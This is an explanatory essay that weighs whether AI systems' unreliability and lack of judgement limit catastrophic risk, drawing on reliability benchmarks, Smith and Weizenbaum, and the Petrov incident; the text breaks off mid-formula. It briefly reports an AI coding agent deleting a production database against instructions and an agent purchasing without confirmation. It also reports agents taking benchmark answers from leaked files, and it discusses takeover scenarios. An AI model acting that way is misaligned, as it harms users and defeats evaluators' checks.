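# Unreliability and lack of judgement as limits on catastrophic risk from AI

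## The argument that unreliable AI limits catastrophic risk

The unreliability argument is the view that AI systems make too many mistakes, and judge too poorly, to cause a catastrophe. Its supporters observe that chatbots write like educated adults but still get simple things wrong. They reason that nobody can leave such systems to make important decisions alone, and that a catastrophe would require doing so. The view has no single author. Several prominent sceptics of AI danger have defended parts of it, mostly in interviews and essays, and these parts are not always consistent with each other.

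A question about a car wash shows the kind of mistake that proponents of this argument have in mind. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all answered that he should walk, even though he needed to take the car there (Jo, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026). Wunderlich then put the question to 53 models, ten times each, and only five answered correctly across the repeated trials (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 2026). In his comparison group of 10,000 people, 71.5% said drive, so people also make this mistake, though less often.

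Newer models do better, and the fault persists. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, gave ten models 100 everyday scenarios, each with an unstated requirement. The five strongest models overlooked the requirement at most 4% of the time. Where some object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, the ten models together chose correctly in only 73% of trials, and when the errand was to have new tyres put on a car across the street, the average model said drive 46% of the time. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found that models often have the missing knowledge and fail to use it. One model, GLM-5.1, noticed that a task was impossible and then went along with it anyway in 86% of such cases. (The team kept only questions that had already defeated a strong model, so its scores are no guide to everyday error rates.)

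All of these systems are language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). A model composes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. Chris Hay of IBM attributes the car-wash answer to this design, saying that a model can get an unfamiliar kind of question wrong. A better-known fault is hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, such as a court case that never took place. "Walk" is a different sort of error, because the advice is useless even though every sentence in the answer about short distances and cold engines may be true.

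Mistakes are more serious when an AI system is an agent, meaning that it takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, rather than only giving an answer. If a chatbot recommends walking to the car wash, the user can notice the mistake and drive instead, but an agent may have acted before anyone reads its reasoning.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument goes as follows.

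1. Today's AI systems are fluent but error-prone, and they lack judgement.
2. So people cannot, and will not, leave them to take consequential judgements unsupervised.
3. An AI catastrophe would need AI systems to take many such judgements correctly and unsupervised.
4. The shortcoming will last.

Therefore AI's errors and lack of judgement lastingly limit catastrophic risk.

Judgement here means deciding well when no rule settles the matter, including knowing when to stop, ask or refuse. A judgement is consequential if an error would be serious and hard to reverse. Supervision means that a human checks the system's decisions, rather than approving them routinely, and has the time, knowledge and power to stop them.

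Writers on both sides use "catastrophic risk" loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain that writers often use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and they use "existential risk" only for human extinction. The unreliability argument covers more than extinction, so "catastrophic risk" here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control.

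AI could cause catastrophic harm in three ways. In misuse, someone who wants to do damage gets help from AI, for instance in designing a pathogen. In an accident, an AI system fails in a setting where failure kills people. In the third case, an AI pursues a goal its makers did not intend and keeps pursuing it when they try to correct it. The standard example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which seizes the world's resources to do so.

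Premise 3 fits that last route best, because an AI system trying to take control from people who resisted it would have to get a long run of difficult decisions right, with no one friendly to catch its mistakes. It fits misuse less well, since the human can supply the judgement and discard bad output. Swoboda and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that researchers repurposed to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, which didn't require the system to decide anything. For accidents the premise looks backwards, because the error causes the harm. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) are sceptical about extinction by rogue AI, yet they think mass death from, say, an automated nuclear strike system is more likely with "flawed, not-so-intelligent AI systems" than with brilliant ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing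 critic of language models, has similarly treated unreliability as a reason for concern. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to argue for it separately for each route, and it looks hard to defend for accidents.

### What "cannot" means, and how strong the conclusion is

The argument relies heavily on an ambiguity in premise 2. "People cannot leave AI systems to take consequential judgements" might be a prediction that the systems would fail if people did, advice that people ought not to trust them, or a prediction that firms, regulators and armies will not permit it.

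A little probability shows how they come apart. Let $L$ be the event that people leave AI systems alone with the relevant decisions, and $C$ the event that the systems get enough of those decisions right to bring a catastrophe about. If premise 3 is true, then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le P(L) \times P(C \mid L).$$

The claim that the systems would fail means that $P(C \mid L)$ is small, and the claim that institutions will not permit it means that $P(L)$ is small. Either probability would be enough on its own if it were small enough. Advising people not to trust the systems lowers neither factor, except to the extent that people follow the advice. If premise 3 is false, the inequality fails, because accidents and misuse then add probability that neither factor covers.

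People may use an AI system even if it is unreliable. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, gives an example. Epic, a maker of medical software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. Doctors still decided whether to act on its alerts, so the tool was not making treatment decisions unsupervised.

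The two factors also tend to move together. As systems improve, they get more decisions right, and people become readier to leave them alone. The protection therefore weakens on both sides at once, which matters for how strong a conclusion the premises can carry. There are three candidates:

- **No catastrophe now.** This needs premises 1 to 3 to hold of the systems that exist today, and says nothing about next year's.
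- **None while the shortcoming lasts.** This needs premises 2 and 3 to go on holding as systems get better but remain unreliable. It does not need premise 4. Someone could accept it and be thoroughly alarmed, if they expected the shortcoming to be gone in two years.
- **None ever.** This needs premise 4 in its strongest form, on which the shortcoming is permanent.

The word "lastingly" in the argument's conclusion can mean anything from a few years to forever. Someone who expects AI to stay unreliable for another decade has reason to think there is time to prepare, which is valuable but much less than permanent safety.

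### Who holds which part

The first premise has the most adherents. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, put it most bluntly in July 2023, when he told BBC radio that existential warnings were about models "that don't currently exist". He said the models Meta was releasing fell far short of autonomy and were in many ways "quite stupid", as The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023) reported. Clegg was describing the models of the day, so his remark supports at most the conclusion that there was no catastrophe to fear in 2023. His point about autonomy is now out of date. Wu and colleagues, writing in July 2026, treat it as settled that language models are proficient at complex mathematics, coding and work as agents. "Quite stupid" is less out of date, since models still get some simple questions wrong, such as ones about car washes.

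Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more theoretical version of this argument in October 2024. He told the Wall Street Journal that people wrongly assume anyone who handles language well is smart, according to TechSpot. He called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." He thought language models fell short of a house cat, which in his view has a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. The progress in mathematics and coding since then is hard to reconcile with a complete inability to reason. The car-wash failures look more like what LeCun described, although the models had often learned the relevant physical fact and did not apply it.

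Richards and colleagues also granted in 2023 that models were easily fooled, hallucinated, and sometimes missed causal inferences. Judging by tests that Li and colleagues ran, this is still true three years later on questions researchers select for difficulty, but much less true on ordinary ones. But Richards and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that progress will fix these faults. Their case against extinction relies instead on the many steps, such as a fully automated economy, at which humans could still intervene.

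Premise 2 draws on Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe a "capability-reliability gap" between what AI methods can do and what people can depend on in the world, where errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but this took over two decades because developers had to show that each version was safe before putting the next one on many more roads. Narayanan and Kapoor say the same gap has been a major barrier to useful agents.

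From here they reach something close to premise 2, in the sense that institutions will not permit it. They argue that a system must perform reliably in less critical work before anyone gives it access to consequential decisions, and that a system without common sense would fail there. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners shut it down and redesign it. Poorly controlled AI, they write, "will be too error prone to make business sense". This argument rests on commercial incentives, and they expressly exclude military AI from it. Testing in less critical work also catches only the faults that appear there. They mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers had evidently not foreseen.

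Narayanan and Kapoor also partly support premise 3. They discuss agents that developers train to maximise a single objective over a long period, the design best known for producing unintended goals, and expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. But they do not make the whole unreliability argument. Much of their confidence comes from audits, monitoring, limits on access, hardened infrastructure and the slow pace at which organisations adopt new technology. Most of these would also be of some use against a reliable system.

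Nobody in this group holds premise 4 for AI in general, so their views don't support the conclusion "none ever". Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. LeCun comes nearest, since he thinks that larger language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, but he expects other designs to get there. Currin (2024) reports on LeCun's lecture at Columbia University about how machines could acquire common sense and the ability to plan while remaining "steerable and safe". LeCun is calm about those future machines because he thinks intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, not because he expects them to be incompetent. He argues this in a post that The Decoder's *'Apex species'* covers, adding that even among humans the smartest are not the ones in charge.

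### Where philosophers would place it

The academic literature has classified arguments against existential risk in more than one way, and the unreliability argument doesn't fit neatly into any of these schemes. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, divides the case for alarm into three claims: superhuman systems will pursue goals, those goals will be bad, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. The unreliability argument is mostly an objection to the last claim. It also bears on the first, through what Grace calls weak "pseudo-agents", systems that push towards an outcome without seizing every opportunity to secure it. Grace imagined a future in which customers mainly wanted tools that transform an input into an output, with little demand for systems that try to bring things about. That future looks less likely now that developers have put a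 great deal of effort into agents. Grace was also writing about superhuman AI, so the mistakes of present-day systems are not relevant to that case.

Swoboda and colleagues set out three popular arguments in numbered premises, and the argument from unreliability is not among them. Their Distraction Argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, is unrelated. The closest to it is the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which is Richards and colleagues' position that a superintelligence would have to pass several points at which people could stop it before it could destroy humanity. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence, by definition far better than humans at planning and persuasion, would find its way past the later checkpoints. That answer does not apply to the unreliability argument as long as premise 1 is true, because the systems in question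 are far less competent than that. They also answer that developers find it hard to recognise dangerous abilities in advance and that commercial pressure gives them a motive to play the danger down, which does bear on premise 2.

The remaining category, the Argument from Human Frailty, holds that AI becomes dangerous only in combination with human failings, so people should work on those failings. One of the failings listed is what the roboticist Noel Sharkey called "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". This failing is a problem for the unreliability argument. If people overrate a fluent system, they will let it make decisions it cannot handle, and premise 2 fails even if premise 1 is entirely true.

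## Fluency, reliability and judgement

People overrate fluent systems partly because fluency is a fair guide to competence in other people. A colleague who explains a tax rule clearly and confidently usually knows the rule, and one who doesn't know it tends to hesitate. Fluency is a poor guide to the competence of language models. Fluency here means the ability to produce well-formed, confident and plausible language or action, whether or not it is correct. It differs from reliability, and both differ from judgement. The first premise of the unreliability argument concerns all three, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

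### Command of language and command of the world

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) divides competence with language in two. Formal competence is getting the form of a language right, as in "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", where the verb agrees with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. Functional competence is using language to achieve things in the world, which draws on abilities that are not specific to language, such as reasoning, knowledge of everyday objects, keeping track of a changing situation and understanding other people.

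The evidence for this division comes from the human brain. Scans show a network of areas that responds when people read or hear sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or work through computer code. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues found roughly the reverse in the language models of the time, which had near-human formal competence in English and patchy functional competence. Models could tell, for example, that "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" was good English, but they could have trouble concluding that the semantics had improved when told that the syntax had.

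The gap has narrowed since then, as the progress in mathematics and coding shows. Developers had already begun to train models for particular skills and connect them to outside tools, rather than relying on next-word prediction alone. The distinction is still useful, and *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on whether such models understand anything, recommends it even to readers who doubt the evidence from neuroscience. Whether the two abilities are separate inside a language model, as they are in the brain, is less clear. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) investigates this because models might have stronger functional abilities if the two were separate.

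Fluency makes errors hard to spot. A simple statistical model trained on *Moby-Dick* completed the phrase "The meaning of life is" with "gulped and gone, bleeds with keenest anguish", and nobody would take medical advice from it. When a modern model is wrong, its sentences look much the same as when it is right. Bayes' theorem shows what the listener loses:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{sounds sure})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{sounds sure})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{sounds sure} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{sounds sure} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

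Suppose a person sounds sure 90% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. The ratio is 3, so hearing her sound sure turns even odds that she is right into odds of three to one. If a model sounds sure 99% of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1, and the listener learns nothing from how sure it sounds. Someone who trusts the model's confidence as they would a person's will believe too many wrong answers and check too few. Actions can mislead in the same way, since a valid command to delete the wrong database runs without an error message.

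This problem dates from the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) explains that ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and turned the sentence into a reply, so a remark about "everybody" might bring the question "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program. ELIZA understood nothing, and its good English came from templates he had written.

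### Reliability

Reliability means behaving consistently, withstanding small changes, failing predictably and keeping failures mild. This four-part definition comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries understand the word. (Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, are both among the team.)

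Consistency is doing the same thing under the same conditions. A bathroom scale is inconsistent if it shows 70 kilos and then 74 a minute later, even if the average of its readings is correct. Robustness is continuing to work when conditions change slightly. A robust car starts on cold mornings as well as warm ones, and a robust customer-service agent understands "end my plan" as well as "cancel my subscription".

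Predictability means that people can tell when a failure is likely. A weather forecaster is predictable in this sense if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance of rain. An AI agent's stated confidence should match its success rate in the same way, so that users know which answers to check. Bounded severity means that failures are tolerable, as when a lift jams between floors instead of falling. Rabanser and colleagues call bounded severity "safety", in a narrow sense that excludes deliberate attacks and the question of whether a system has the right values.

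All of this differs from average accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task in a proportion $p$ of its runs, they score its consistency on that task as $(2p-1)^2$. The score is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails, so a model that wrongly recommended walking to the car wash ten times out of ten would be perfectly consistent.

Two other measures help to separate accuracy from reliability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

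$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

Two agents can both be right half the time across a set of tasks but differ in consistency. If one always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the others, its average pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (the chance that all k succeed) are both 50%, however many attempts it gets. If the other has an even chance on every attempt at every task, its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%. A high pass@k is enough for a burglar trying door handles, who needs only one door to open, but an airline needs a high pass^k because every flight has to succeed.

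Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They leave severity out because averaging it in could give an excellent score to an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a disaster the other 1%. Aviation addresses severity directly by aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. "Unreliable" can therefore mean either inconsistent or prone to severe failures. Inconsistency might prevent an AI system from completing a long and harmful plan, but severe failures are dangerous in themselves and are no reason to worry less about the system.

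Reliability is also distinct from capability. A modest system can be more reliable within its range than a very capable one. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability among the models they tested.

### Three things people mean by judgement

People use "judgement" to mean at least three abilities. A sensible adult often has all of them, but a machine could have one without the others.

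One part of judgement is weighing the details of a situation that the rules don't cover. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gives the example of childcare. A child left in charge who lets a catastrophe happen might protest, "But I did everything you said!" Parents leave their children with adults because an adult will notice things that the parents didn't mention. The car-wash question is a very small test of this ability, since the user never says that the car has to be at the car wash.

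Another part of judgement is knowing one's limits. This overlaps with predictability, because a system has to detect that it is likely to fail before it can stop or ask for help. It must also act on what it detects. GLM-5.1 noticed that tasks were impossible but usually went along with them anyway. Rabanser and colleagues mention a more serious lapse, in which OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the confirmation it was supposed to get from the user.

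The third is caring about what is at stake. A nurse who cares about her patient checks a dose that looks odd even if nobody would blame her for giving it. Caring is different from deciding well. A con artist can weigh particulars very well and be indifferent to his victims, and a terrified parent can care a great deal and still choose badly. A trainee surgeon who cares and knows her limits may call for a senior colleague because she can't yet weigh the particulars herself.

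### Weizenbaum and Smith on what computers lack

The reaction to ELIZA led Weizenbaum to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which argues that some decisions should never be left to computers. He distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to computation, from choosing, which Just Tech's summary of the book calls "the product of judgment, not calculation". His objection applied even when a computer's answer was correct. In a passage quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), he granted that a computer might sometimes reach the right legal or psychiatric conclusion, but held that it would always do so on grounds that nobody ought to accept.

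Weizenbaum therefore saw the limit as ethical. Since nobody then knew how to make computers wise, he concluded, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This conclusion restates premise 2 as advice. In *Wisdom and Machines*, a largely admiring review, Angus (1979) pointed out that Weizenbaum explains at length what is wrong with calculation but leaves the reader wondering what his own concept of judgement is.

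Smith tried to fill that gap in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do well "reckoning", which his talk abstract *Reckoning and Judgment* describes as a kind of calculative rationality. Judgement is deliberative thought that is fair-minded, suited to the situation, and grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He expected reckoning systems to change the world, but thought that nothing in AI as then conceived came near to judgement. *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* (Smith, 2019) briefly gives his reasons.

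Smith starts from the claim that the world does not come already divided into objects. *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate*, in the London Review of Books, describes his example of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario. On a map, each island has a clear outline. In an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water, it is hard to say where an island ends, or even how many there are. Early AI started from something like the map, because its programmers supplied the concepts. Smith credits machine learning with working from something more like the photograph.

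But a system with judgement must also treat its picture of the world as something that could be wrong. If Smith seemed to see his coffee cup leap two inches into the air, he would suspect that he had blinked, that somebody had jostled the desk, or that an earthquake had started. Because he knows that cups don't leap, he would take the sight as evidence of a mistake and look for it. Smith thinks a reckoning system cannot do this, because it works with the representations it receives and has no commitment to the world they represent. He adds that such a commitment requires something to be at stake for the system, which must "give a damn", in a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland.

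Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that this standard is highly idealised. People often fail to meet it. The sensible way to choose between a person who could exercise judgement but frequently doesn't and a machine that only reckons is to compare how often each goes wrong and how bad the results are. Smith also gives no test for telling which tasks need judgement and which need only reckoning, so his distinction is hard to apply to a particular job.

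### Whether only behaviour matters

A functionalist would go further than Pamuk. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, so a machine that did everything a caring person does, for the same sort of reasons, would care. Someone assessing risk needs only the weaker claim that a pathogen or a missile kills people whether or not the system that helped to release it had any stake in the outcome.

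This is a good reply to one reassuring use of Smith's ideas. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who admired his work, quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden: "The robots won't take over because they couldn't care less." A chess program beats people without caring about winning, and the imagined paperclip machine would likewise only have to keep choosing actions that led to more paperclips. It would be less dangerous if it cared about the people in its way.

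The evidence since 2019 also raises a problem for Smith's account. If the account predicts that machines without commitment to the world will keep making mistakes that a sensible person would catch, the car-wash failures support it. But the strongest models that Li and colleagues tested rarely overlooked an unstated requirement, even though nobody had given them a stake in anything. If the account instead predicts nothing about behaviour, so that a system could behave impeccably while only reckoning, it may be right about minds but is no guide to how much harm AI can do.

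The functionalist also faces a difficulty, because people can only observe behaviour in situations that have already come up. Mitchell borrows an illustration from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. However many cases developers test, a catastrophe may start with one they didn't think of. Parents who trust a babysitter to handle an emergency usually have no record of how she handled earlier ones, and they rely partly on the fact that she cares about the children. If AI systems don't care about anything, people lose one of their usual reasons to expect good behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

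That is a reason for caution, and Smith drew the same lesson. According to passages that Mitchell quotes, one of the two things that terrified him was "that we will rely on reckoning systems in situations that require genuine judgment". He feared that premise 2 would turn out to be false.

### Stanislav Petrov

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for the country's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov's job was to pass warnings up the chain of command. He reported the warnings as a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

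Petrov later explained that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that the ground radars showed nothing. He could not be sure, and he put the odds at about even. His response was close to Smith's example of the coffee cup, because he treated a reading that made little sense as evidence of a fault in the system. All three kinds of judgement seem to have played a part. He weighed details that his instructions did not settle, recognised the limits of his knowledge and his instruments, and understood how serious a mistake would be.

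Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation before acting. Nobody knows how close the incident came to causing a war. The story is also famous because he guessed correctly, and an officer who dismissed a real attack on similar grounds would be remembered differently. Even so, his judgement removed one of the steps by which a machine fault could have led to a nuclear exchange.

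The unreliability argument treats lack of judgement as a limit on harm, but in Petrov's case it would have removed a safeguard. An automatic system in his place that passed on every warning as instructed would have been more consistent than a human officer, and it would have passed on the false alarm. A functionalist can answer that the instructions were at fault, and that a rule against relaying a small attack without radar confirmation would have produced the same result with no caring involved. That is true, and designers should write such rules. But they would have to think of the rule beforehand, and Petrov dealt with a case for which the existing rules were inadequate.

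### Reliable systems without judgement, and the reverse

Reliability and judgement can each occur without the other, as four cases show.

| | Good judgement | Poor or no judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | The crew of US Airways Flight 1549 (2009) | ELIZA (1960s) |
| **Unreliable** | The Soviet warning post on Petrov's shift (1983) | Replit's coding agent (2025) |

Airline crews are about as reliable as people get, thanks to training, checklists and having two pilots. In January 2009 a flock of geese disabled both engines of Flight 1549 shortly after it left New York, and the checklist for that emergency was written for an aircraft at a much higher altitude. Captain Chesley Sullenberger judged that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The crew could follow reliable routines for most of what they did, but they needed judgement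 for what the checklist did not cover.

ELIZA was reliable at its small task. It followed fixed rules, had a reply for any English sentence, and at worst sounded silly. It had no judgement, so it could not have recognised that a distressed user needed a doctor. For its failures to stay mild, people had to use it as a demonstration, not as the treatment some enthusiasts proposed.

The Soviet warning post is in the unreliable row because the equipment gave a false alarm and the human response depended on who was working that night. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders. On another shift, the warning might have gone up the chain of command. One person's good judgement is valuable, but an organisation can't count on that person being present.

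Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database, the live data that a business runs on, despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues treat this as a failure of robustness and of bounded severity. The assistant also failed to stop and ask before doing something irreversible. A system can have both faults and still have the access it needs to do damage.

### Which meaning each premise needs

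Premise 1 is easiest to defend as a claim about behaviour, namely that today's systems are inconsistent, sometimes fail badly, and are poor at weighing particulars or recognising their limits. Researchers can measure all of these. The separate claim that the systems don't care about anything may also be true, but tests of accuracy cannot establish it.

Premise 2 needs different support depending on how one reads it. If it predicts that the systems would fail if left alone, it requires low reliability on consequential decisions, especially a low pass^k, and poor weighing of particulars. If it is a prediction about institutions, it depends on how reliable people believe the systems to be, and fluency can make people overestimate that reliability. Whether a system knows its limits also matters here, because people could much more easily trust it with the remaining decisions if it asked for help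 at the right moments. Only if the premise is read as advice can it rest on the absence of caring alone, as it did for Weizenbaum.

Premise 3 requires an AI system that can weigh particulars, and do so reliably enough to carry out a long plan, but it does not require one that cares about people. A system that cared about people and knew when to refuse would be less useful for causing a catastrophe, so the lack of those qualities offers no protection.

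For the argument to succeed, the shortcoming in premise 4 must be the one that supports premises 2 and 3, so unreliability and poor weighing of particulars must persist. Smith's arguments are the most ambitious for a deep and lasting deficiency in AI as currently conceived, but they mainly support the claim that such systems lack a stake in the world. A machine could still lack that stake long after it became reliable enough, and good enough at weighing particulars, to carry out a catastrophic plan.

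## How reliable current systems are

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who proposed the four-part definition of reliability, have made the most detailed measurements of whether agents behave consistently and recognise their limits. They released a first version of their study in February 2026 and later published a corrected and enlarged version at a leading machine-learning conference. This version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

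Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. GAIA has 165 questions that most people could answer with a web browser and enough time, though the harder ones take many steps and several tools. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It exchanges messages with a simulated passenger, looks up information in a database, and changes or cancels bookings under the airline's rules. It succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

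The team ran every task five times under identical conditions to see whether the agent got the same result. They had another model reword each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations. They injected faults, mostly timeouts and server errors, into a fifth of the agent's tool calls, renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. They also used a language model to search the transcripts for broken rules, such as refunding too much money or opening an account without checking who was asking.

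These tests produce twelve scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the team posts its results.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | | |
| Same result on repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
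| Similar use of time and money | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| **Robustness** | | |
| To tool failures | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| To changed data formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| To reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| **Predictability** | | |
| Confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Confidence separates successes from failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Both of these combined | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| **Severity** | | |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67 | 0.99 |
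| Mildness of violations | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| **Overall reliability (without severity)** | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| **Accuracy** | 17% | 80% |

The team's formula for consistency over repeated runs gives a score of 0.36 to a task that an agent gets right four times out of five, and 0.04 to one that it gets right three times out of five. The agent with the best average, 0.87, therefore had mixed results over five identical runs on between 14% and 20% of tasks. The middle agent, which scored 0.70, had mixed results on between 31% and 47%. Users may see more variation, because the team turned off the main source of randomness in models that allowed it. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a problem.

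Agents coped well with tool crashes but less well with reworded requests. Most recent models handled rewording on the airline tasks, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. The team thinks this is because an airline agent can do only a few things with a booking, so a slight misreading does little damage. On the open web, a misreading can start a search in the wrong direction, and every later step builds on that mistake.

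The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones, although wrong charges and refunds remained common. Ten of the fifteen agents scored between 0.39 and 0.50 for the mildness of their violations, roughly "medium" on the team's severity scale.

### Whether reliability is improving

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily but the team found only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

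How small the improvement in reliability looks depends partly on how it is measured. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and the least accurate agent already scored 0.92 on it, so that third had little room to rise. If both measures are judged by how far they fall short of a perfect score, reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller. Between the lowest and highest agents, the shortfall in reliability shrinks from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4, while the error rate shrinks from 83% to 20%, a factor of about four.

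Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan raise a similar doubt themselves in *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version. They write that agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They expect slower progress because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that consistency and predictability would matter much less if agents were almost always right. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think this would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. They present this as a forecast, but the most accurate agent in their tests got 80%.

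The first version of the study understated consistency because a mistake in the formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, even if the agent got it right four times out of five. The blog post's range of 30% to 75% for consistency is therefore too low. The team also found that agents could get the answers to GAIA questions from a file on the test computer or from websites that had copied the benchmark. They blocked these routes before publishing the final results.

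The design has other limits. The two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of the work people give agents, and no task lasted longer than ten minutes. The team ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a better one might raise the scores. They used GPT-4o, an old model, to judge whether agents had broken rules, and it also makes mistakes. They did not test deliberate attacks. A person would not score 1 either, since anyone who answered 165 research questions five times would sometimes make mistakes.

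The Princeton team has not yet tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, but there are accuracy results for these models on professional work. On Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* leaderboard, which has 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents go through a client's records, look for problems the client may have missed, and prepare the tax work. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking scheme. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate at 10.8%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 4.8%.

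Both companies sell data and services to AI developers, so they have some interest in hard tests that expose gaps in training. Even so, their results show that the newest models still often fail at long professional tasks when the pass mark is high. The results show little about how consistent the models are, because a pass rate alone cannot measure consistency.

### How long a task can be

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then gives the tasks to an agent and fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If $t$ is the human time, the curve has the form

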